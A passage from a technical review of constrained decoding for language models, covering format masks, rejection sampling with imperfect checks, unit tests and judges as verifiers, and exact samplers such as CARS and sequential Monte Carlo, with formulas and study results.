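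Park and colleagues found a similar mixture in practice. They compared masking with a sampler that moves towards the restricted target as it draws more outputs, using short programming problems and 2,000 samples per problem. The two methods solved nearly the same problems. On one problem where the sampler quickly came close to the target, it produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, the sampler produced 69 and masking produced 363, but the sampler was still far from the target, so this result gives little evidence of how the target would perform.

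### Do format masks make models less accurate?

Most of the public argument about masks concerns formats such as JSON. It started with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text, instructions to use a format, and JSON mode, in which the provider's software ensures valid JSON. On mathematics and logic tasks, accuracy was generally lower with stricter formats. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers.

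These comparisons changed several things at once. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. Prompts also had large effects without any mask. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields. The newer gpt-4o-mini scored 91.7% on these problems when OpenAI's software enforced an exact JSON layout, compared with 94.6% in free text and 87.2% with format instructions alone.

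Two papers from early 2026 still attribute much of the harm to the mask. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) argues that masks can discard sound reasoning because of minor format violations. Reddy and colleagues report that the generated tokens had an average probability of 0.393 with a mask, and 0.527 when the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the masked answer. But token probability doesn't measure accuracy, and the draft both gives the model more context and changes what the mask removes. An experiment that isolates the mask's effect has to keep the prompt fixed and only switch the mask on or off.

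In April 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it with a mask, using four formats and three sets of problems in mathematics, science and logic. For the six open models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered it by 4.2 points to 57.3%, and enforcing that format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6 points to 55.7%. The table shows each model's change from free text in percentage points.

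| Model | Format in the prompt | Same prompts with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

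Some effects were larger than the averages. When Qwen3 8B had to answer competition mathematics problems in JSON, the prompt lowered its score by 9.1 points and the mask lowered it by another 6.5. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON masks, but when the mask enforced XML, another data format, its mathematics score fell from 88.9% in free text to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% in the same test. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON masks and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

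### Why studies disagree about the mask's effect

The formula for $Q(y)$ seems to rule out any loss from the mask. With a fixed prompt, masking never lowers the probability of a permitted output, so accuracy can't fall if every correct output is permitted. *Constrained Decoding* proves this for the final answer with the preceding reasoning held fixed, and the same argument covers whole outputs. The result also holds when the software always takes the most probable token, because if it gives a permitted answer without a mask, it gives the same answer with one.

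Lee and colleagues could still measure a loss from masking because they also gave credit for correct answers in malformed outputs. If an output did not parse, their software searched its text for the answer, and for mathematics a second model judged the response. Only 55.7% of outputs followed the format without a mask, so the mask ruled out many outputs that could have earned credit.

*Constrained Decoding* scores more strictly, counting a record as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block markers. In one of its tests, Gemma 2 9B had to put both its reasoning and its answer to the school mathematics problems into JSON. It scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with a mask that required valid JSON and a whole number. Only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs parsed, so the 0% doesn't measure the model's arithmetic. A mask should help developers whose software rejects malformed records, but it may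 slightly reduce accuracy for those whose software can recover answers from them.

A format mask made almost no difference when the models already followed the format. *Constrained Decoding* includes a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B, which reasoned in free text before answering in JSON, scored 53.6% with or without a format mask. It scored 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one such puzzle, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the stricter mask corrected to "aady". That gain came from specifying the length of the right answer, so it is not evidence about format masks in general.

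The finding that masking barely reduces accuracy doesn't quite support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that better sampling methods can recover little accuracy. The restricted target's accuracy on a question is the accuracy of the unmasked outputs that comply with the format, which can be higher than the accuracy of all unmasked outputs together. In the two-letter example with *ba* as the correct answer, adding a mask changes almost nothing, yet the restricted target is right nine times as often. It is easy to check whether real format rules have this effect by scoring only the compliant outputs for each question.

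The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that the prompt usually matters more than the mask. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) mentions another study that used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But none of the comparisons above includes the largest current commercial models, and most use formats with only a reasoning field and an answer field. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to program code or function calls, where the grammar enforces part of what makes an answer correct.

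Letting the model reason before imposing a format recovers most of the loss. When the model answered in free text and then converted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, with roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* does both in one pass by switching the mask on only for the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in the *Constrained Decoding* tests. The permitted mass is then 1 throughout the reasoning, so the mask doesn't affect the reasoning. Drawing from the restricted target would, because that target gives more probability to reasoning that tends to lead to a well-formed answer, whether or not the answer is right.

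## Filtering finished outputs and drawing again

Masks usually don't reproduce the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs, because software can't compute how likely every partial text is to end up valid. Rejection sampling avoids this problem by checking only finished outputs, but generating the discarded outputs can take a lot of computation, and a faulty check can accept invalid outputs or reject valid ones.

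### The loop and why it is exact

With a limit of $B$ draws, the procedure is:

1. Draw a whole output $y$ from the model, with no mask.
2. Run the check, which gives $c(y) = 1$ if the output is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden.
3. If $c(y) = 1$, return $y$ and stop.
4. Otherwise discard $y$. If this was draw number $B$, report failure. If not, go back to step 1.

The first section showed that the loop without a limit samples the restricted target, by summing probabilities over all draws. The outputs returned at any given draw also follow this target. A draw returns $y$ with probability $P(y)c(y)$ and returns any output with probability $G$, so an output returned at that draw is $y$ with probability $P(y)c(y)/G = P^{*}(y)$, however many draws came before.

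The loop therefore remains exact when it has a limit. A small $B$ makes failure more likely, but the outputs that the loop does return for a given prompt still have the right odds.

The proof assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and several common shortcuts violate this assumption. If the software always takes the most probable token, or reuses the same random seed, it produces the same rejected output every time. If it adds an error message to the prompt after a failure, more outputs may pass, but they come from a different distribution. Less obviously, running several draws in parallel and returning the first permitted one to finish favours short outputs. The software should instead return the permitted output with the lowest draw number, even if a later draw finishes first.

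### What the discarded outputs cost

Let $E$ be the average number of draws. The loop always makes one draw, and with probability $1-G$ it has to start again, so $E = 1 + (1-G)E$, which gives $E = 1/G$. The chance that all $B$ draws fail is $(1-G)^B$. To keep this below some small $\delta$, the limit $B$ must be at least $\ln \delta / \ln(1-G)$, or roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/G$.

| Acceptance rate | Average draws | Chance that 10 draws all fail | Draws needed for a 99% chance of success |
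|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10.8% | 9.3 | 32% | 41 |
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 459 |
| 0.66% | 152 | 94% | 699 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 |

The average number of draws needed to get an accepted output is a poor limit on retries. When the acceptance rate is low, sampling with that limit fails to produce an accepted output about 37% of the time. A 99% chance of success requires a limit about 4.6 times as high.

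A model that rarely breaks a rule at any one step can still have an acceptance rate of only 0.66%. If each of 500 tokens has a 1% chance of violating the rule, the whole output passes with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.66%, and the loop needs about 152 draws on average. At 1,000 tokens, it needs about 23,000, because doubling the length squares the expected number of draws.

The software can save some of this work by checking the text as it grows and stopping a draw at the first violation. This doesn't affect the odds, because the loop would have discarded those outputs anyway. In the 500-token example, an average draw then lasts about 99 tokens, and the total per returned output falls from about 76,000 tokens to about 15,000. Adaptive methods, which also avoid repeating beginnings that have already failed, can save more. A mask would need only 500 tokens. If the violation is a single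 banned token with the same 1% probability at every step, the mask also doesn't distort the odds among outputs of this length. Rejection sampling makes more sense when the check requires the finished text, for instance because it runs a program the model has written.

Adding filters can multiply the number of draws needed to get an accepted output. If the filters act independently, the combined acceptance rate is the product of their individual rates, so three filters that each pass half of the outputs need 8 draws on average, and ten need 1,024. Real filters may not act independently. Two filters that each pass half of the outputs together pass half if they reject the same ones, and none if each rejects what the other accepts. A developer therefore has to measure the combined acceptance rate directly.

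Suppose a document has ten sections and each passes its own filter half of the time. Redrawing the whole document until every section passes takes an average of 1,024 drafts, or 10,240 sections, while redrawing each section until it passes takes an average of only 20 sections. But redrawing section by section works like a mask on whole sections. It rescales the odds one section at a time, so it causes the same kind of distortion whenever an early section affects the chances that later ones pass.

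### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

These formulas apply to a single prompt, and acceptance rates can differ greatly between prompts. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of draws for half of a developer's prompts and 0.1% for the other half. The easy prompts take 1.1 draws on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so the average across all prompts is about 500. Applying the formula to the average acceptance rate, about 45%, would give only 2.2 draws.

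A limit of ten draws per prompt caps the computation, but the loop then fails on 49.5% of the prompts, nearly all of them hard. If every prompt had the average acceptance rate of 45%, it would fail on only about 0.25%. The returned outputs have the right probabilities for each prompt, but 99% of them answer easy prompts, so a dataset built from them would contain almost no hard cases.

This also happens with real models. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used a public collection of answers to competition mathematics problems and accepted only the correct ones. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

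When many prompts share a fixed number of draws, giving more of them to the harder prompts can waste draws. For a prompt with acceptance rate $G$, the chance that draw number $k+1$ is the first to succeed is $G(1-G)^k$, which is largest when $G = 1/(k+1)$. If the developer fixes each prompt's number of draws in advance, raising it from 15 to 16 therefore helps most for a prompt that accepts about 6% of its outputs. For prompts with much lower rates, the extra draw would probably fail too. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) reviewed 221 papers on dividing up a language model's computation and found at least 13 that gave more draws to harder prompts.

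The developer has to know which prompts are which. Bae replayed stored answers from a small model, Pythia-1.4B, with an average of 16 draws per problem and a check that made no errors. Drawing for each unsolved problem in turn solved 14% of the problems. Using estimates based on a related model's past results on the same problems raised this to about 27%, but without such information no method did noticeably better than taking turns. Such estimates help people who run the same prompts repeatedly, such as developers testing each new version of a model, but they don't help much with new questions.

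### When the check makes mistakes

A parser can decide without error whether a text is valid JSON. Checks on content or correctness are usually less reliable, but *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of selecting among repeated draws assume the check is accurate.

Suppose a model's outputs violate the rule with probability $b$. The check misses a share $m$ of the violations and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the permitted outputs. A single draw then passes the check with probability

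$$A = bm + (1-b)(1-f),$$

where the first term counts violations and the second counts permitted outputs. Since the loop runs until something passes, the share of released outputs that violate the rule is

$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

With a limit of $B$ draws, the chance that the loop releases a violation is this share times $1-(1-A)^B$. Iyengar gives the same formula for the chance of releasing a correct answer, with the second term of $A$ as the numerator of the fraction. The table uses a check that misses 2% of violations and wrongly rejects 10% of permitted outputs.

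| Violation rate of the model | Average draws until one passes | Violation released, no limit | Violation released, up to 10 draws | Violation released, 1 draw then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 9.3 | 17% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 35 | 69% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 48 | 96% | 18% | 2.0% |

The same check that releases a violation 2% of the time at a violation rate of 50% does so 69% of the time at 99%. Permitted outputs have become so rare that the loop usually meets a missed violation first. If the software refuses after one failed draw, it releases a violation with probability only $bm$, which can never exceed the miss rate. (The few outputs that it does release are just as likely to be violations. There are fewer of them because it usually refuses.)

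An imperfect check therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by $m/(1-f)$, here 1/45, rather than reducing them to zero. Subtracting 3.8 from a token's logit has the same effect on that token's odds. As with any finite penalty, violations can remain likely if the model made them likely enough to begin with.

This formula treats misses as random, but many checks miss the same outputs every time, like the earlier filter that rejects a phrase and passes its near-copy. With probability 0.6 on the phrase and 0.1 on the near-copy, $b = 0.7$, $m = 1/7$ and $f = 0$, and the formula gives the same 25% as before. The phrase still has probability zero, but the near-copy always passes, so every redraw is another chance for the model to produce it.

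If a filter has the same false-alarm rate for every permitted output, their relative probabilities stay the same, and the main effect is that the loop needs more draws. If the rate varies, the loop returns each permitted output $y$ in proportion to $P(y)(1-f(y))$, where $f(y)$ is the false-alarm rate for $y$. For example, a toxicity filter that often rejects harmless text in a particular dialect would make that dialect rarer in the results.

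### An early experiment with unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect check affects the results of redrawing until an output passes. They were responding to the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by drawing programs until one passed its unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with correct answers.

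Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few tests, and other researchers had published extended versions with many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended ones as the standard for correctness. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

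A model's accuracy can't exceed the share of correct programs among those that pass the filter, however many programs it writes. This ceiling is lower for weaker models. For several weak models, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single draw, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited draws.

To explain the pattern, Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model with two kinds of problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimated that 58% of the problems were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and the rest were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests passed every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. These values give the following results for a loop that stops at the first program to pass.

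| Draw that ends the loop | Releases a correct program | Releases an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| first | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| any later draw | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| total | 71.6% | 28.4% |

From the third draw on, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the tests are the same, because most of the easy problems already have a passing program and nearly all the remaining ones are hard. Compared with stopping after one draw, drawing without limit releases a correct program for another 16% of problems and an incorrect one for another 17%.

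Whether more draws are worthwhile depends on how much harm an incorrect program does. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and an incorrect one as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and replayed the stored HumanEval programs in 1,000 random orders. At a loss of 4, the best limit on draws was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough losses, it was better not to use the model at all. At a loss of 0, more draws never lowered the score. The best limit varied a lot between model families at low losses, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

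The size of the effect depends on the tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong, and these problems accounted for most of the difference between models. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling. The models are now old, but the ceiling follows from the error formula and applies to any model whose check lets some wrong answers through.

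### How the miss rate depends on the model

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison with 17 models and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two papers report different percentages. Iyengar's is the miss rate $m$, while the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model, even though the tests miss more of its errors, because it makes far fewer of them. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the tests miss 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the tests miss 31% of its errors, the figure is about 3%.

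A miss rate measured on one model may therefore be much too low for its successor. Iyengar found a simple correction for reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed score threshold, incorrect answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one for 16 of 19 reward models. When he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened for only 9 of the 19. The same correction can't be applied to unit tests, because they have no score threshold to adjust.

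The tolerable miss rate also depends on how often the model violates the rule. In the earlier example with 10% false alarms, keeping violations below 1% of released outputs requires a miss rate below 0.9% if the model violates the rule half of the time, and below about 0.009% if it does so 99% of the time. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive the same relationship for systems that search for new results, such as proofs or molecules, and train on those that pass the check. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid results become rarer while the check's miss rate stays the same, so a growing share of the accepted results is wrong, which they call a contamination trap. Training can make this worse, because an accepted wrong result may become more likely in later draws.

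### Checking the same answer several times

One remedy is to check each output more than once. If a check's errors were random and independent, requiring an output to pass three times would cut a 2% miss rate to 0.0008% but raise a 10% false-alarm rate to 27%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result about majority votes over independent checks of the same answer, but notes that it doesn't cover drawing different answers, which is a separate procedure. It also warns that repeated agreement doesn't show that a learned judge is reliable.

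In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 53% and 96%, so it was slightly worse at stopping errors. In general, a majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones.

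On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 16 draws per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 3.3 percentage points. A developer can find out which case applies only by testing the judges on labelled answers.

A model can produce right answers far more often than a selection method can pick them out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 draws and to 98.4% in 10,000. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a reward model, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

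In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combine many unreliable checks to try to narrow this gap. Weighting 33 reward models and judges by their accuracy gave results up to 11.2 percentage points better than a plain average. Learning the weights normally takes a lot of labelled answers, so their method, Weaver, estimates each check's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

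Weaver's calculation assumes that, given whether an answer is right or wrong, the checks err independently of one another. That is doubtful when so many judges accept the same wrong answers, though the method may still rank answers well enough. In Iyengar's tests, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score got 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems right, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it got about 43%, worse than a single judge call. Picking the highest score also doesn't enforce a ban, because it returns an answer even if every draw violates the rule. A veto still needs a threshold below which the software releases nothing.

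### How many draws to allow

A developer who knew the violation rate for each prompt could easily calculate the best limit on the number of draws. One more draw releases a permitted output with probability $(1-b)(1-f)$ and a violation with probability $bm$. With the check from the earlier table, the ratio of the first probability to the second is 45 when $b$ is 0.5 and 0.45 when $b$ is 0.99. Ignoring the computation it requires, another draw is worthwhile if this ratio exceeds the harm of a violation divided by the benefit of a permitted answer.

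The developer usually doesn't know $b$, but each rejection gives some evidence about it. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary, with a violation rate of 1%, and 1% are risky, with a violation rate of 99%. The check rejects about 97% of draws on risky prompts and 11% on ordinary ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is risky by about nine.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is risky | Permitted outputs per violation on the next draw |
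|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2,200 |
| 1 | 8% | 450 |
| 2 | 45% | 56 |
| 3 | 88% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.2 |

The software should allow two draws before refusing if a violation does 100 times as much harm as a permitted answer does good, and only one if it does 1,000 times as much. These numbers depend on the assumed mix of prompts, but the limit falls steeply as the relative harm increases whenever a few prompts produce most of the violations.

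Refusing early also discards some acceptable outputs. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix faults in real software. Without a check, a single attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. Requiring a language model to approve the fix lowered this to 25.1%, because the model rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. The benchmark counts only successes, so skipping the check was better when only one attempt was allowed. A developer enforcing a ban might accept the loss, because a refusal is less harmful than a violation.

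A limit on draws per request also doesn't stop users from asking again. With a limit of one draw, the software releases a violation on a risky prompt about 2% of the time, but a user who sends that prompt fifty times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Resending the prompt has the same effect as redrawing, so the software has to count rejections across a user's requests as well as within each one.

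## Methods that keep the ban and restore the model's own odds

Masks are fast but change the odds among permitted outputs. Rejection sampling keeps those odds but can discard hundreds of outputs for each one it returns. Several newer methods still give banned outputs exactly zero probability and aim for the model's own odds with less computation than plain rejection sampling. Some discard outputs but learn from each one, some generate several candidates for every output they return, and others do most of their computation during training.

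A sampler is *exact* if every output it returns follows the restricted target. It is *exact in the limit* if its error shrinks to zero with more computation, although its odds may be wrong whenever it stops. It is *approximate* if some error remains however much computation it uses. The two-letter example from the first section, whose rule permits only *aa* and *ba*, is small enough to compare the methods by hand. The restricted target gives *aa* a probability of 8.3%, while a mask gives it 90%.

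### Learning from earlier outputs

The 2024 paper *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* introduced a sampler called ASAp ("adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures"). ASAp uses a mask for every output, but it also multiplies each permitted token's probability by an estimate of the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid output. All estimates start at 1, so the first output is sampled with ordinary masking. During generation, ASAp records how much probability the mask removes at each step, then lowers the estimates for that output's prefixes.

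In the two-letter example, the first output is *aa* 90% of the time. While generating it, the software has computed that only 1% of the probability after *a* leads to a permitted output, so it lowers the estimate for *a* from 1 to 0.01. The next output starts with *a* with probability $0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)$, or 8.3%, which is almost exactly right. But if the first output is *ba*, the software lowers only the estimate for *b*, from 1 to 0.99. The next output is *aa* with probability 90.1%, which is slightly worse than the original 90%.

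ASAp is therefore exact only in the limit, and its odds can get worse before they converge. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. When the task was to write test scripts for the database engine SQLite, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the restricted target than masked samples.

Parys and colleagues removed this error in a method called CARS (constrained adaptive rejection sampling), which they published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. CARS also remembers invalid beginnings, but it rejects bad outputs instead of forcing them to become valid:

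1. Draw a whole output from the model, avoiding every beginning already stored as invalid.
2. Store the invalid beginnings that this draw revealed.
3. If the output is permitted, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The software keeps the stored beginnings in a tree. For each partial text $h$ in the tree, it also keeps $r(h)$, the probability that the unmasked model would continue from $h$ without running into a stored beginning. It draws the next token $v$ with probability

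$$p(v \mid h)\,\frac{r(hv)}{r(h)}.$$

If $r$ equaled the future validity, this rule would draw exactly from the restricted target. But $r$ is usually too high because the software hasn't found every invalid beginning yet, and some draws still fail.

These failures don't change the odds among permitted outputs. Let $r_0$ be the value of $r$ before the first token. The software never stores a beginning that could still lead to a permitted output, so the next draw produces each permitted output $y$ with probability $P(y)/r_0$. The divisor is the same for every permitted output, so CARS is exact from the first draw onwards once forbidden outputs are discarded.

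In the two-letter example, the first draw is usually *ab*. Once the software has stored it, the remaining outputs have a total probability of 0.109, of which 0.108 belongs to permitted ones, so the next draw passes 99% of the time. On average, the method needs 1.9 draws to produce its first output, compared with 9.3 for plain rejection.

An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would do equally well here. It stores only the beginning that caused the rejection. CARS also stores every other token that a mask would have removed along the way, which makes a large difference when many tokens are invalid. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums that use only the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1. If the model writes "0++", adaptive rejection sampling stores only that beginning, while CARS also stores the other tokens that were invalid at each step.

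| Text so far | Continuations that CARS stores as invalid | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | anything other than 0 or 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | anything other than a plus sign or the end marker | 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.248 |
| 0+ | a second plus sign | 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.091 |

The older method stores only "0++" and removes 0.09 of the probability. CARS removes all three amounts, about 0.64 in total (the paper gives 0.63). The next draw's chance of passing therefore rises by a factor of about 2.8 with CARS and 1.1 with the older method.

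The gap is wider with real vocabularies. In one of the paper's programming tasks, the grammar permitted only one of 128,256 tokens at the first position. CARS removed all the others after a single query to the grammar, while the older method would have had to draw and reject them one by one.

Parys and colleagues tested both methods on fuzzing, the testing of programs with many varied input files. In some cases, adaptive rejection sampling still rejected more than 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples, while CARS was rejecting 70% to 95% after 100. For XML files, CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid files. Plain rejection sampling and adaptive rejection sampling failed to produce 100 within the limit of 2,000 draws. A variant that learns only which first tokens are invalid needed 893 draws, which shows that invalid first tokens caused many of the rejections.

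The files from CARS caused the XML software to run about 7,985 lines of its code, compared with 7,115 for files generated with masking. Files from an approximate sampler, described below, reached 7,965, so exact odds brought almost no further benefit in this test.

CARS works best when many forbidden outputs start with the same tokens. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, the software can detect a violation only after 19 freely chosen tokens, so each failure rules out only a tiny share of the probability. CARS also works poorly when the model almost never follows the rule. With one SQL grammar, no exact method got 100 valid files from the two Qwen models within 2,000 draws.

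The stored probabilities apply to only one prompt, because the model's probabilities change with the prompt. A tester who wants 1,000 files from the same prompt benefits more with every draw. The added benefit shrinks over time, so Parys and colleagues suggest that the software can eventually stop updating the tree, which doesn't affect the odds. A service that answers each prompt once can use only the failures within that request.

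### Going back part of the way

Restarting from the beginning after every failure becomes impractical when violations can occur anywhere in a long text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by accepting a small error in the odds. When a text breaks the rule, the method stores the failure and calculates the new probabilities as CARS would. It then goes through the failed text from the start and keeps each token with probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, up to a maximum of 1. It redraws the first token it rejects and continues from there. Most of the text is usually kept, because storing a failure tends to change only the most recent tokens' probabilities by much.

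In the two-letter example, storing *ab* lowers the probability of starting with *a* from 0.9 to 0.083. The software therefore keeps the *a* about 9% of the time and otherwise replaces it with *b*. Overall, it returns *aa* with probability 9.1%. This is slightly above the target of 8.3% because outputs that pass on the first attempt never go through this test.

Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to write texts without a given vowel, such as instructions for tying a tie without the letter *i*. Four AI researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. The "intent" rating measures whether the text avoids the letter by choosing suitable words.

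| Method | Model runs per token returned | Quality (1 to 5) | Intent (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Mask | 1 | 3.56 | 2.32 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.2 | 4.52 | 2.84 |
| Restart after each failure | 321 | 1.72 | 2.36 |

With a mask, the model often dropped letters or replaced them with lookalike Cyrillic ones. Going back further let the model choose a different word. The restarting method scored badly mainly because it hit a limit of 2,000 model runs, often after only a few words. The test used only 25 prompts, but the difference in computation is too large to be due to chance.

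Melcer and colleagues call the restarting method ASAp and describe it as exact, while Parys and colleagues call ASAp exact only in the limit. Both are right, because they are describing different procedures. The version in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* draws without a mask and rejects failures, so it is a form of adaptive rejection sampling.

### Weighting several candidates

*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several candidates in parallel. At each step, the software samples each candidate's next token under the mask and multiplies the candidate's weight by the permitted mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. At the end, it returns one candidate, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The weights correct for masking, which divides each output's probability by the product of its permitted masses.

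Suppose the software runs ten candidates in the two-letter example, and nine of them start with *a*. The mask allows both letters at the first step, so every weight stays at 1. At the second step, the mask allows only *a*.

| Candidates | Permitted mass at the second step | New weight of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine that started with *a* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09/1.08 = 8.3% |
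| one that started with *b* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99/1.08 = 91.7% |

These shares match the restricted target only because exactly one of the ten candidates started with *b*. In 35% of runs, none would, and the software would have to return *aa*. Averaged over all runs, the probability of *aa* is 39% with ten candidates and about 9% with a hundred. The method converges to the restricted target as the number of candidates grows.

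For longer outputs, the software uses the weights during generation. After some steps, it draws a new set of candidates from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. This copies promising beginnings and drops others. For example, under the five-letter word limit from the first section, Lipkin and colleagues consider a candidate that reads "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The total probability of the permitted tokens drops sharply at this point, so the software will probably replace the candidate with a copy of a better one. The disadvantage is that the set becomes less varied, because the copies share their beginnings.

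Grammar engines quickly compute the total probability of the permitted tokens, but checking the whole vocabulary is too slow for rules that must run a separate program for each token. Lipkin and colleagues therefore developed *adaptive weighted rejection sampling*, which draws a token from the model's probabilities and checks it against the rule. If the rule forbids the token, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as it would under a mask.

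To estimate the permitted mass, the software then continues until it accepts a token a second time. Let $\psi$ be the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance, and let $n$ be the number of rejections in both rounds together. The estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}.$$

In the five-token example from the first section, the rule bans *all*, which has probability 0.422, and the true permitted mass is 0.578. Three things can happen:

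| Rejections | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *all* in the first round | 0.422 | 0.578/2 = 0.289 |
| *all* in the second round | 0.578 × 0.422 = 0.244 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| none | 0.578 × 0.578 = 0.334 | 1 |

If *all* comes up in the first round, the software multiplies the candidate's weight by 0.289. No single estimate is correct, but their average, weighted by their probabilities, is the correct value, 0.578. This is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to remain exact in the limit.

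Lipkin and colleagues found that the software typically had to check only two or three tokens per step. On a task with complicated text patterns, generating an output took 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.91 seconds when the software checked the whole vocabulary. The table shows how the accuracy of versions of Llama 3.1 8B changed on four tasks when the researchers added weights and ran five candidates.

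| Task | No restriction | Masked odds | Five weighted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| JSON with a given layout | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

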